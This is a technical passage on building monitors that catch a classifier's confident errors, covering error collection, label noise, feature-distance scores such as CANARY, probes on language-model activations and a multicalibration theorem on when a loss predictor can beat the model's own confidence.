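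CIFAR-100 was the exception because its classifier had memorised much of its training data. The classifier was 95.6% accurate on training images and 66.0% accurate on held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 errors on the 45,000 training images and 1,700 on the 5,000 held-out images. The held-out set therefore provided almost as many errors, and they were more typical of the errors the classifier makes on new images.

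The results suggest that the training images, which are more plentiful, are generally a usable source of errors if accuracy is similar on both sets. The wider the gap in accuracy, the more the training images understate the base model's weaknesses. A wide gap degrades yes-or-no labels more than true-class probability, because a classifier that has memorised its training set makes almost no errors on it.

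Cross-fitting obtains errors on unseen data without permanently setting any aside. With five parts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into five parts.
2. Train a temporary model on four of them and record its errors on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
4. Train the monitor on the errors from all five parts.
5. Train the final base model on all the data.

The developer with 50,000 images would collect roughly 375 confident errors instead of 75, without taking any training data from the base model. This would require five extra training runs.

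However, these errors come from the temporary models, not from the base model that the monitor will watch. A weakness caused by the data, such as too few images in rain, will probably appear in all the models. One that arises by chance in a single training run will not, so learning it doesn't help the monitor. Each temporary model also trains on less data, so it makes somewhat more errors than the base model. Separately trained networks also arrange their internal features differently, so a monitor that uses those features may not work as well on the base model. Class probabilities avoid this problem because they have the same meaning in every network.

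Related examples, such as the frames of a single traffic sign, must stay in the same part of the data. Song and colleagues divided their data by person. For each test, they trained 15 temporary versions of both classifiers, each time leaving out one of 15 people, and a final version to use on the people in the test.

### Giving rare errors more weight

Even after errors are collected, they can remain much rarer than correct predictions. *$TCP_\alpha$* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies for this imbalance on a classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second clips. The classifier made about one error for every eight correct predictions. The monitor is a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input, as in ConfidNet.

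They also designed a new target. Every correct prediction gets the value 1, and a wrong prediction gets

true-class probability / (confidence + true-class probability + α)

where α is 1 divided by the number of classes. For the two errors in the 43-class table, this gives 0.46 and 0.004, almost the same as their true-class probabilities. All errors fall below 0.5, so they no longer overlap with correct predictions. The new target is in effect a yes-or-no label that also grades the errors by severity.

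The table gives average precision in percent. Confidence scored 50.6, and random alarms would have scored about 11.

| Target | Plain training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 25.4 | 83.1 |
| True-class probability divided by confidence | 32.6 | 76.0 |
| New target | 74.3 | 96.0 |

With plain training, the monitor that learned true-class probability did much worse than confidence because too many of its strongest alarms were false, even though it ranked slightly better over all pairs of errors and correct predictions. Balancing the training mattered more than the choice between the two older targets. In balanced training, each batch of 64 clips contained about 20 errors, and each error was weighted by how rare its class was among the errors.

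When errors outnumbered correct predictions by about three to one in each batch, average precision for the new target fell to 52.8%, because the monitor began assigning low confidence to many correct predictions. Duplicating the errors in the training set gave 29.9%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This result is surprisingly low, since balanced batches also repeat the same errors many times.

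Yes-or-no labels scored only 25.9% on ragas. In a second task, detecting vocal ornaments, errors were much more common, at about one for every two correct predictions. On that task, yes-or-no labels scored 81.6% and true-class probability scored 76.6%, though the new target again did best. A numerical target seems to help most when errors are scarce.

Balanced training also distorts the monitor's output. A monitor trained on 2.2 correct predictions per error but used on data with 8.1 overstates the odds of an error by a factor of about 3.7. The developer has to choose the cut-off on data with the natural ratio of correct predictions to errors.

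The monitor's 96% may not carry over to other recordings. On another collection of concerts, it scored 40.2%, while confidence scored 60.4%. After Singh and colleagues retrained the monitor on 5% of the new collection's labelled training clips, it reached 97.9%. If the training and test data both included clips from the same concerts, the monitor could have learned to recognise those concerts, which would explain both the high scores and the low score before retraining.

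### Deliberately degraded inputs

A developer can also produce failures by damaging good inputs. The literature review in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) lists training on artificial failures among the approaches that have worked. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a method with seven steps, which they tried on German speed limit signs:

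1. Identify conditions that could harm the base model, and find ways to simulate them. They chose haze and blur.
2. Apply every combination of strengths to a set of clean images. Five levels of haze and five of blur turned 4,110 images into 25 sets with 102,750 images in total.
3. Measure the base model's accuracy on each set.
4. Label each set by the resulting level of safety. An accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed, and less than 40% meant ending autonomous driving.
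5. Combine the sets and divide the images into training and test data.
6. Train a monitor to predict the label from the image.
7. Test the monitor.

Of the 25 sets, 15 fell into the top level, 7 into the middle one and 3 into the lowest. The monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the right level, compared with 60% for always answering "normal driving".

This monitor estimates how bad the viewing conditions are, not whether a particular prediction is wrong. Every image in a set gets the same label. The base model was 98% accurate on clean images, so it misclassified about 80 of them, all labeled as normal driving. A set with 72% accuracy is also labeled as normal driving, although more than a quarter of its predictions are wrong. A system with this monitor would still need another monitor to detect confident errors in good weather.

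The test was also fairly easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the monitor had almost certainly trained on other versions of nearly every sign in the test data. It had also trained on the same levels of haze and blur. They acknowledge that real disturbances are less uniform, and that the chosen accuracy limits determine how many dangerous outputs the monitor misses and how many false warnings it gives.

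The developer could extend this by labeling each degraded image with the base model's loss or error on it. This would produce thousands of failures from images that already have labels. However, degrading images might mostly cause low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold already catches. The developer can check this by counting how many of the new errors have confidence above the threshold.

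### Paying people to find errors

None of these methods can reveal a weakness that is missing from the labelled data. Checking random cases takes too much work if the dangerous ones are rare enough. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the filter misses 5% of those, a person has to read more than 20,000 pages on average to find one miss. Reading only the pages on which the filter is unsure takes less work, but it skips the confident errors.

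The researchers instead paid people on a crowdsourcing site to find pages that the filter would misclassify. At first, participants waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the filter's classification immediately. Participants then mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, which are easy to find, so the researchers made finding missed hate speech a separate task. In the final design, the payment rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents a page.

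The researchers compared this with checking pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores:

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

About a quarter of the errors that participants found had a confidence of 100%. Most errors in the samples were close calls.

The errors that people found had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others correctly. But that model did poorly on the errors from the samples, and a model trained on the sampled errors did poorly on those that people had found. A monitor that learns only from sampled errors may therefore miss a whole type of confident error.

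In 2019, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* made the search more systematic. It derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then challenges people with one rule at a time.

Errors found this way are good training material, but they show only that a weakness exists, not how often it occurs, so a developer cannot use them to set the monitor's cut-off or estimate its false-alarm rate. People can also submit only what they can find or make. Anyone can search for web pages, but few people could produce a new chest X-ray that fools a classifier.

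### When the recorded label is wrong

All these labels depend on the recorded class being correct, because a high loss can mean that either the base model or the recorded class is wrong. If the base model correctly reads a sign as 30 with a confidence of 0.99 but the annotator entered 80, the loss is at least 4.6 and the prediction looks like a confident error. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) includes this loss among the standard ways of finding annotation mistakes.

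Even a few wrong labels can swamp the confident errors. In the first section's example, the base model made 75 confident errors and 8,500 confident correct predictions on 10,000 images. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong, at random:

| | Real errors | Correct predictions with a wrong label | Share of apparent errors that are not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 75 | 85 | 53% |

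More than half of the apparent confident errors would be annotation mistakes. That share grows as the base model improves, because real errors become rarer while the wrong labels remain. Annotation mistakes most affect labels that mark only confident errors.

Even the best-known datasets contain wrong labels. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers long considered ImageNet free of errors before others found wrong labels in it. In some fields, even experts disagree on some labels. Song and colleagues cite a finding that human experts agree on sleep stages about 83% of the time, so some of the "errors" in their study may be cases on which experts would differ.

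Random annotation mistakes mostly add noise, because nothing in the image predicts them. Mistakes that depend on the image are more harmful. If annotators often mislabel small or blurred signs, the monitor can learn to reject such signs even when the base model reads them correctly.

Deleting every example with a suspiciously high loss would be a mistake because it would remove the real confident errors along with the false ones. It can also remove rare classes. In an illustration by Chibane and colleagues, one of two classes made up 10% of the data, and each class contained five wrong labels. The ten examples the detector ranked as most suspect all came from the small class, because the model was generally less confident about that class. When the model was calibrated first, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

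It is better to have people recheck the apparent confident errors. In the invented example, that means 160 of the 10,000 images, few enough for several experts to examine each one. The reviewers should not see the base model's prediction while rechecking, because people tend to adopt a machine's answer. The check will still miss images on which the annotator and the base model made the same mistake.

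## What can a monitor look at besides the confidence score?

Besides the confidence score, a monitor can use the other class probabilities, the base model's internal features, the raw input, the answers of other models, and data from outside the system, such as a map. Each of these helps only if it tends to differ between errors and correct predictions that have the same confidence.

### The other class probabilities

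The usual summary of all the class probabilities is entropy, which is low when one class has almost all the probability and high when many classes share it. Entropy ignores which classes are involved, however. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score called Rel-U that takes the classes into account:

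score = sum over all pairs of different classes i and j of d_ij × p_i × p_j

Here p_i and p_j are the probabilities of classes i and j, and d_ij is large if splitting probability between the two classes is typical of errors. To find d_ij, a developer runs the base model on labelled images and multiplies the two probabilities for each image. The developer then averages the products separately for errors and correct predictions, and takes a weighted difference of the two averages. If the difference is negative, d_ij is zero.

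Suppose a sign classifier often confuses the limits 30 and 80, so d is 1 for that pair and 0.1 for the others:

| "Limit 30" | "Limit 80" | "Stop" | Entropy | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.164 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.034 |

Confidence and entropy are the same for both predictions, but Rel-U is nearly five times as high for the one that leans towards 80.

Dadalto and colleagues tested Rel-U on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two network designs and five training methods. They set each detection method's threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, then counted the errors it also accepted. Rel-U did best in 11 of 20 experiments, using only hundreds to a few thousand labelled examples. Averaged over all thresholds, though, the detection methods ranked predictions about equally well.

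Rel-U also gives a low score to any error made with very high confidence, whichever class comes second. The score cannot exceed the largest d times (1 − confidence²), and the second factor is 0.19 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.002 at 0.999. Dadalto and colleagues tune a temperature too, which can spread the probabilities out before the calculation.

### What a single number leaves out

ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, computes 768 internal features for each image, and confidence reduces them to one number. From any point in this 768-dimensional space, confidence rises fastest in one direction, and a small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves confidence practically unchanged. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but quite different features.

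*A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses this argument to explain why confidence misses errors. By itself, the argument shows only that the directions confidence ignores could contain more information. It applies to any smooth single-number score, even a perfect one, and the ignored directions might contain only noise. The paper acknowledges this and uses experiments to find which of the ignored variation is associated with errors. The result is CANARY, a detector that doesn't require training a second network.

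### How CANARY works

1. Run the base model on its training images and keep the features of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, using principal component analysis, and remove them. On ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 numbers per image, called the residual.
3. Store the residuals separately for each class.
4. For a new image, take the class that the base model predicts. Measure the distance from the new residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored residuals of that class.
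5. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
6. Combine the two percentiles into one score.

In symbols, step 2 computes

r = (I − V Vᵀ)(f − m)

where f is the image's feature vector, m is the average feature vector, I is the identity matrix and V contains the 512 directions as columns. The main directions are supposed to be the ones that separate the classes, which the last layer already uses. An unusual residual means that the image differs from correctly classified examples of its predicted class in some other respect.

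Let s_c be the share of correct validation predictions whose confidence is no higher than the new one, and s_r the share whose distance is larger. Both are high for a typical correct prediction. The combined score is

S = w × ln(s_c) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

The developer chooses the weight w using ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 for the paper's five main networks, so confidence always had the larger weight.

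Suppose two predictions both have s_c = 0.60, but one has s_r = 0.50 and the other has s_r = 0.01. With w = 0.8, their scores are −0.55 and −1.33. The second prediction's unusual residual lowers its score as much as a drop in s_c from 0.60 to about 0.23 would. With w = 0.95, the same residual lowers the score only as much as a drop in s_c from 0.60 to 0.49 would.

Because the score uses logarithms, distance has the most influence where confidence is highest. With w = 0.95, raising the confidence s_c from 0.95 to 1 adds only 0.05 to the score, while lowering the distance term s_r from 0.50 to 0.05 subtracts 0.12. Raising s_c from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.66, which the same change in s_r cannot offset. This suits a monitor placed behind a confidence threshold, which has to find errors among predictions that are all confident.

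### What CANARY achieved

The main tests used five networks trained on ImageNet, each under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths, a set of unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A), and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition, according to the paper's main measure, the gap to a perfect rejection rule averaged over all coverage levels.

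In the table, "ranking" means how often a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error. The last three columns are averages over the 77 conditions.

| Network | Ranking by confidence, ordinary images | Weight w | Gap, confidence | Gap, CANARY | Gain in ranking, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 5.82% | 5.78% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 8.23% | 8.13% | 0.12 |
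| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 6.14% | 5.69% | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 7.42% | 6.66% | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 8.75% | 7.80% | 0.88 |

CANARY closed about a tenth of the gap for the two networks whose confidence was least informative and about a hundredth for the two whose confidence was most informative. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation images to roughly predict the gain. The paper supports this by comparing two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training. The version whose confidence ranked predictions better gained 0.08 points, and the other gained 0.42.

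The count of 382 makes these gains look more impressive than they are. All but 10 of the 385 conditions are damaged versions of the same photographs. With a weight of 0.95, the combined score also stays close to confidence, which leaves little room to do worse. Still, the worst drop in ranking was 0.02 percentage points, and no other method in the comparison was nearly as reliable. On a damaged version of CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 136 of 150 conditions, but another feature-based method had a better average.

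Under changed conditions, the gain can be small even when the confidence score is weak. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence ranked a correct prediction above an error only 55.4% of the time, and CANARY raised this to 55.6%. The largest gain in ranking over a whole dataset was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

The paper pools results for errors at every level of confidence, although its subtitle is about catching "silent, confident failures". The results therefore don't show what share of confident errors CANARY catches, or how many false alarms it raises among confident predictions. Even if the average gain is small, the gain at high confidence could be larger, as the logarithms suggest, but confirming this would require a separate test.

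According to the paper, CANARY cannot detect one type of confident error, in which the input looks typical of the wrong class in every respect. The input's residual is then close to the stored ones, so the distance does not flag the error. An example would be an 80 sign that dirt has made look exactly like a 30. Many of the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A apparently do differ detectably from typical examples of the wrong class, since CANARY outperformed the confidence score on that dataset for all five main networks.

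### Why most feature distances lost to confidence

Researchers had measured distances in feature space long before CANARY, mostly to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These methods were worse at detecting errors than the confidence score alone. The table shows how often each one ranked a correct prediction above an error, averaged over the same 77 conditions.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
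|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |
| Trust Score | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Distance to nearest training images of any class | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average for a class, adjusted for how widely the features vary. As a monitor on ViT-B/16, it did worse than guessing.

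The paper's main explanation is that these distances mostly repeat information already in the confidence score. For example, an image halfway between the typical 30 sign and the typical 80 sign is far from both, but the classifier's confidence is also low. In one experiment, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the ranking by 5.6 points when distance was the only signal, but by only about 0.2 points when distance was combined with confidence.

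On the unfamiliar photographs in ImageNet-A, comparison with the predicted class still helped every network, while comparison with the whole training set made the combined score for ViT-B/16 worse than confidence alone. Mahalanobis distance assumes that features follow a bell curve, an assumption that counting neighbours does not require. In four of the five main networks, the residuals had far more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

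Removing the main directions seems to matter much less than the explanation suggests. In the paper's tests, varying the share removed from none to 90% changed the ranking by the combined score by at most 0.21 points. For Swin-B the change was less than 0.1 points, compared with CANARY's total gain of 0.79. The paper's interpretation is that combining the distance with confidence already cancels the redundant part. If so, the main practical benefit of removing directions is that the stored residuals take up less space.

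Trust Score, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, comes closest to CANARY among the older distances. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. An image 2 units from the predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class has a score of 3. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. On ImageNet-A, Trust Score beat both confidence and CANARY with ConvNeXt-B, at 73.4%, but with ResNet-50 it fell to 42.0%, 13 points below confidence. *ShiftGuard* also reports a negative result for feature distance. A developer who uses a feature distance should therefore combine it with confidence and test it on the particular network.

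### Other models and the raw input

CANARY needs the base model's internal features, which the seller of a finished classifier may not provide. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, present a monitor called SPROUT that needs only the input and the class probabilities in operation. It combines nine kinds of measure:

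| Information | Measures |
|---|---|
| The input alone | Share of values outside their usual range; error of a network that compresses and rebuilds the input |
| Class probabilities | One minus the confidence; entropy |
| Other classifiers | Uncertainty of a simple probabilistic classifier; agreement with one other classifier; agreement with several; agreement with copies trained on different parts of the data |
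| Similar training examples | Share that the base model assigns to the same class |

A second stage uses these numbers to accept or reject each prediction. For classifiers of tabular data, this stage is a random forest, a set of 30 decision trees that vote. Khokhar and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million predictions, each marked as right or wrong, from nine types of classifier on 26 datasets. They then tested it on five other datasets and repeated the process with different selections of datasets. The datasets covered network intrusions, attacks on biometric systems, failing hard disks and industrial sensors.

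The random forest receives only the uncertainty measures, not the original data, so a developer can reuse it for a new classifier on a new task. The developer then doesn't have to collect errors for each classifier, which is the hardest part of building a monitor. Reusing the forest assumes that a given combination of measures means much the same thing for a fingerprint as for a hard disk. The developer still needs training data for the new task, because seven of the nine measures use it.

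Khokhar and colleagues report that, across 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers, SPROUT consistently rejected a significant portion of errors, and in some cases all of them. Catching every error means little unless the number of false alarms is also known. SPROUT's labels also mark errors at every level of confidence, and two of its measures are confidence and entropy, so the monitor could score well by learning to reject low-confidence predictions, as in loss-based labelling. Its gain on confident errors would have to be measured only on predictions that pass a confidence threshold.

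Images are harder for SPROUT than tabular data. A single pixel has no meaningful usual range of values, neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and similarity between whole images is slow to compute and often misleading. Khokhar and colleagues regard four of the nine measures as unsuitable or unreliable for most images, which leaves SPROUT with mainly the class probabilities and agreement with other classifiers.

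Checking for agreement with a second classifier can be powerful, as the sleep study by Song and colleagues showed, but the second classifier has to be very accurate on easy inputs. Suppose it disagrees with 45 of the 75 confident errors in the first section's example. If it also disagrees with 5% of the correct predictions, only about 1 alarm in 10 flags an actual error, about the same as for the monitor in that example. If it disagrees with 1% of them, about 1 in 3 does. Training both classifiers on the same data makes shared mistakes more likely.

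### Data from outside the system

A monitor can check a prediction against information from outside the image being classified. A map, for example, records the speed limit independently of the camera, so it can be used even when blur or dirt makes a sign unreadable. If the classifier outputs 80 with a confidence of 0.99 on a street that the map lists as 30, the conflict is a strong reason to reject the prediction. Other sources include a second camera frame, a laser scanner, or a patient's earlier X-rays.

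Outside data also contain errors. A map may be out of date, and it will not contain temporary limit signs at roadworks. If the monitor rejects every conflict with the map, the car will use its fallback at many of the signs that matter most. A detector can instead learn how much weight to give a conflict, as Han and colleagues' detector did with information about the documents given to a language model.

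### Confident answers from language models

Two 2026 studies of language models provide more direct evidence. The models in both studies give open-ended answers to questions instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, but the monitor still has to reject wrong answers.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models 22,267 factual questions and separately examined answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each successive piece of its answer. Models trained to follow instructions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the versions without that training.

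Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers for two such models. The best signal from the output was the entropy of the final probabilities. It was higher for an error than for a correct answer 68.6% of the time for Mistral-7B and 73.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B. The confidence score achieved 66.1% and 72.3%, even though all the answers fell within a narrow range of confidence.

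Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question ten times with some randomness and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. It did little better than guessing, at 53.5% and 51.6%. In about 70% of cases, the models repeated their wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy when a system rejects the most doubtful 20% of all confident answers. The last two rows are calculated from those accuracies.

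| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 5,537 | 6,965 |
| Accuracy before rejection | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy after rejecting 20% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Confident-error recall | 30% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 14% |

Rejecting 20% of the answers at random would have caught 20% of the errors. Rejecting by entropy catches more, but most of the confident errors still get through. Raising the confidence threshold until the system rejected 20% of the answers would produce the same figures as in the table, so for these models, entropy added practically nothing to confidence at this coverage.

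Signals from inside the model may work better than output signals. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, to tell confident errors from confident correct answers. Given one of each, the probe picked out the error 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the layer and the version of Mistral-7B. The comparison of output signals used different versions, so the improvement is uncertain. It is also unclear where the probe's 2,000 confident errors came from for the original model without instruction training, because the paper elsewhere counts only 97.

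Part of the probe's success could also come from recognising the type of question. The questions came from two collections, one with many obscure subjects. In one set of results for Mistral-7B, that collection supplied 72% of the confident errors but only 50% of the confident correct answers. If the probe's data had the same proportions, recognising the collection would be enough to rank a confident error and a confident correct answer in the right order about 61% of the time. That would be useful to a monitor, but a developer could get the same information from the question itself.

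Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested probes on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They inserted a wrong result for an early step and let the model continue. The probes distinguished problems with an inserted error from clean ones more than 98% of the time in all five models, and they also recognised types of error they had not been trained on. But their scores predicted whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong only about as well as chance, with a ranking accuracy of 47% to 53%.

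The two results are compatible, because the probes learned from different labels. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on right and wrong answers, while Goel and colleagues trained theirs to detect a corrupted problem and then used the same score to predict failure. Their models also solved at most 31% of the clean problems, so few answers could change from right to wrong, and the failure estimates are rough. Even so, the experiment shows that a monitor can recognise bad conditions almost perfectly and still provide no information about which predictions will fail under them.

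### Access, cost and gain

| Source of information | Access needed | Cost | Result on confident errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Model output | Almost none | Entropy ranked 69% and 73% of pairs correctly; no better than a stricter threshold at 80% coverage |
| Feature distance (CANARY) | Internal features and training images | About 0.6 GB of storage and 50 microseconds per image | Not measured separately |
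| Probe on internal numbers | Model interior and labelled errors | One logistic regression | 73% to 82%, on other model versions |
| Other models and input checks (SPROUT) | Input, output and training data | Training and running several models | Not measured separately |
| Repeated sampling | Repeated queries | Ten extra runs per question | 52% and 54%, close to guessing |
| Outside data | A map, second sensor or similar source | Depends on the source | No comparable figure |

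The percentages come from language models and may not apply to a classifier of road signs or X-rays. CANARY's computational overhead is reported for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with an ordinary graphics card.

A developer with access to the model's interior and a set of labelled validation images can try CANARY without labelling any new errors. A probe takes equally little compute to run but needs a supply of confident errors for training. Without internal access, the main options are a second model and outside data, and the choice depends on what causes the errors. A second model can correct a weakness specific to the first, but if the photograph is unreadable, the system needs data from another source, as the next section explains.

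## When can a monitor know something the classifier does not?

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a second model, such as a monitor, can predict the base model's loss better than the base model's own probabilities do only if those probabilities are not multicalibrated. This means that they are too high or too low for some group of inputs that the second model can recognise. A developer could in principle use the same information to correct the base model. The monitor can still be useful, because whoever runs it often cannot make that correction, and because the correction may leave most of the errors in place.

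### Two groups with the same confidence

The theorem is easiest to follow with two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier reports a probability p that the input belongs to class 1, and y is the true class. Squared loss, (y − p)², keeps the arithmetic simple.

Any reported probability implies an estimate of the classifier's own loss. If p is right, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

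self-estimate = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose a classifier reports a 0.95 probability of no pneumonia for each of 10,000 chest X-rays, half from scanner A and half from scanner B. Of the patients at scanner A, 99% do not have pneumonia, compared with 91% at scanner B.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of class 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True share of class 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
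| Self-estimate of the loss | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Actual average loss | 0.0115 | 0.0835 | 0.0475 |
| Missed cases of pneumonia | 50 | 450 | 500 |

For scanner A, the actual average loss is 0.99 × 0.05² + 0.01 × 0.95² = 0.0115. The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, and its self-estimate is right on average. But the self-estimate is about four times the actual loss for scanner A and little more than half the actual loss for scanner B.

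As with the road signs in clear weather and rain, a confidence threshold cannot separate the two groups. A monitor that recognises the scanner can reject everything from scanner B. It then catches 450 of the 500 errors and lowers selective risk from 5% to 1%, but it also rejects 4,550 correct predictions.

The obvious fix is for the classifier to report a confidence of 0.99 for scanner A and 0.91 for scanner B. Rejecting predictions below 0.95 would then give exactly the same decisions as the monitor. However, the classifier would still predict "no pneumonia" for every patient and miss the same 500 cases, and its average loss would fall only from 0.0475 to 0.0459. Its confidence would be more informative, but the system would still have to reject the doubtful predictions.

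### The theorem

Gollakota and colleagues measure how much better a loss predictor does than the self-estimate:

advantage = average of (loss − self-estimate)² − average of (loss − predicted loss)²

A loss predictor that outputs 0.0115 for scanner A and 0.0835 for scanner B differs from the self-estimate by 0.036 in each group. Its advantage is 0.036², or about 0.0013.

The possible advantage depends on what information the loss predictor receives:

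| Access | Information | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | The reported probability | Ordinary miscalibration |
| Input | The probability and the input | Miscalibration within a group of inputs |
| Representation | The probability, the input and further features | Miscalibration within a group that those features help to identify |

In the X-ray example, a loss predictor that receives only the prediction has no advantage, because the classifier gives every image the same probability and correctly estimates the average loss. A loss predictor with access to the image can have an advantage if the scanner leaves a visible trace.

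In addition to the input, a monitor may receive features from inside the base model or from elsewhere, such as another model or a doctor's notes. A sufficiently large monitor could compute the internal features from the input itself, but providing them can save a small monitor from having to do so. Outside features can contain information that is missing from the input.

To measure multicalibration error, Gollakota and colleagues multiply the prediction error, y − p, by a weight between −1 and 1 that may depend on any of this information. If the classifier is multicalibrated, the average of the product is close to zero for every weight in a chosen collection. The multicalibration error is the largest average, ignoring its sign. The theorem connects it to the largest advantage that any loss predictor in a given family can achieve:

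½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in a slightly larger family)

The larger family also includes blends of the self-estimate and the original loss predictors. The weights come from the loss predictors, so the theorem covers only groups that this family can identify.

The proof rests on an identity that anyone can check by setting y to 0 or 1:

loss − self-estimate = (y − p) × (1 − 2p)

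The error in the self-estimate is thus the prediction error times a factor that depends only on p. Let δ be the difference between the predicted loss and the self-estimate. Multiplying out the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

advantage = 2 × average of [δ × (1 − 2p) × (y − p)] − average of δ²

The last term can only lower the advantage, so the average in square brackets must be at least half the advantage. This is the average of the prediction error multiplied by the weight δ × (1 − 2p). If the average is above zero, the classifier is not multicalibrated, and the weight identifies the inputs where it goes wrong. For the X-rays, δ is −0.036 for scanner A and +0.036 for scanner B, and the average is 0.0013.

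The other half of the proof starts from a known failure, where the average in the square brackets is β for some δ between −1 and 1. Adding β × δ to the self-estimate then gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². In the X-ray example, δ can be −1 for scanner A and +1 for scanner B, which makes β equal to 0.036. The adjusted estimates are 0.0115 for scanner A and 0.0835 for scanner B, exactly their true average losses.

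Because the guaranteed advantage depends on the square of β, a failure of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, which a developer could easily miss in a limited test set. A loss predictor that finds nothing also rules out failures only in the groups it was able to recognise.

A loss predictor can have an advantage without being a useful monitor. For example, if a classifier reports 0.99 confidence for every input but is right 95% of the time in every group, a loss predictor gains an advantage by correcting the overconfidence. It still predicts the same loss for every input, so the system cannot use it to choose which predictions to reject. A useful monitor needs an advantage that remains after ordinary calibration.

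### Why calibration matters most at high confidence

The factor 1 − 2p determines how strongly a calibration error affects the loss. The factor is zero at p = 0.5, because the squared loss is 0.25 whichever class is correct. A classifier that reports 0.5 for every input therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, even if all of them belong to class 1. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot.

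The table shows how much the expected loss rises if the true share of class 1 is four percentage points below the reported probability p. For cross-entropy loss, the rise is −0.04 × ln((1 − p) / p).

| Reported probability | Rise in squared loss | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 0.036 | 0.118 |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.184 |

A calibration error of a given size is therefore easiest to detect through the loss when the classifier is confident, especially with cross-entropy, which loss-based labelling uses. The blind spot near 0.5 doesn't matter for a monitor of confident errors, since a confidence threshold already rejects those predictions. The theorem assumes that the loss has an upper limit. Cross-entropy has none, so a developer who wants the guarantee must keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

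### How much loss predictors gain in practice

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relation on two public datasets, one about credit defaults and one about bank marketing. They trained six types of classifier and four types of loss predictor, and gave the loss predictors the input and the classifier's reported probability. They measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, based on features such as occupation, education and gender, and used the worst subgroup's calibration error as their measure of multicalibration.

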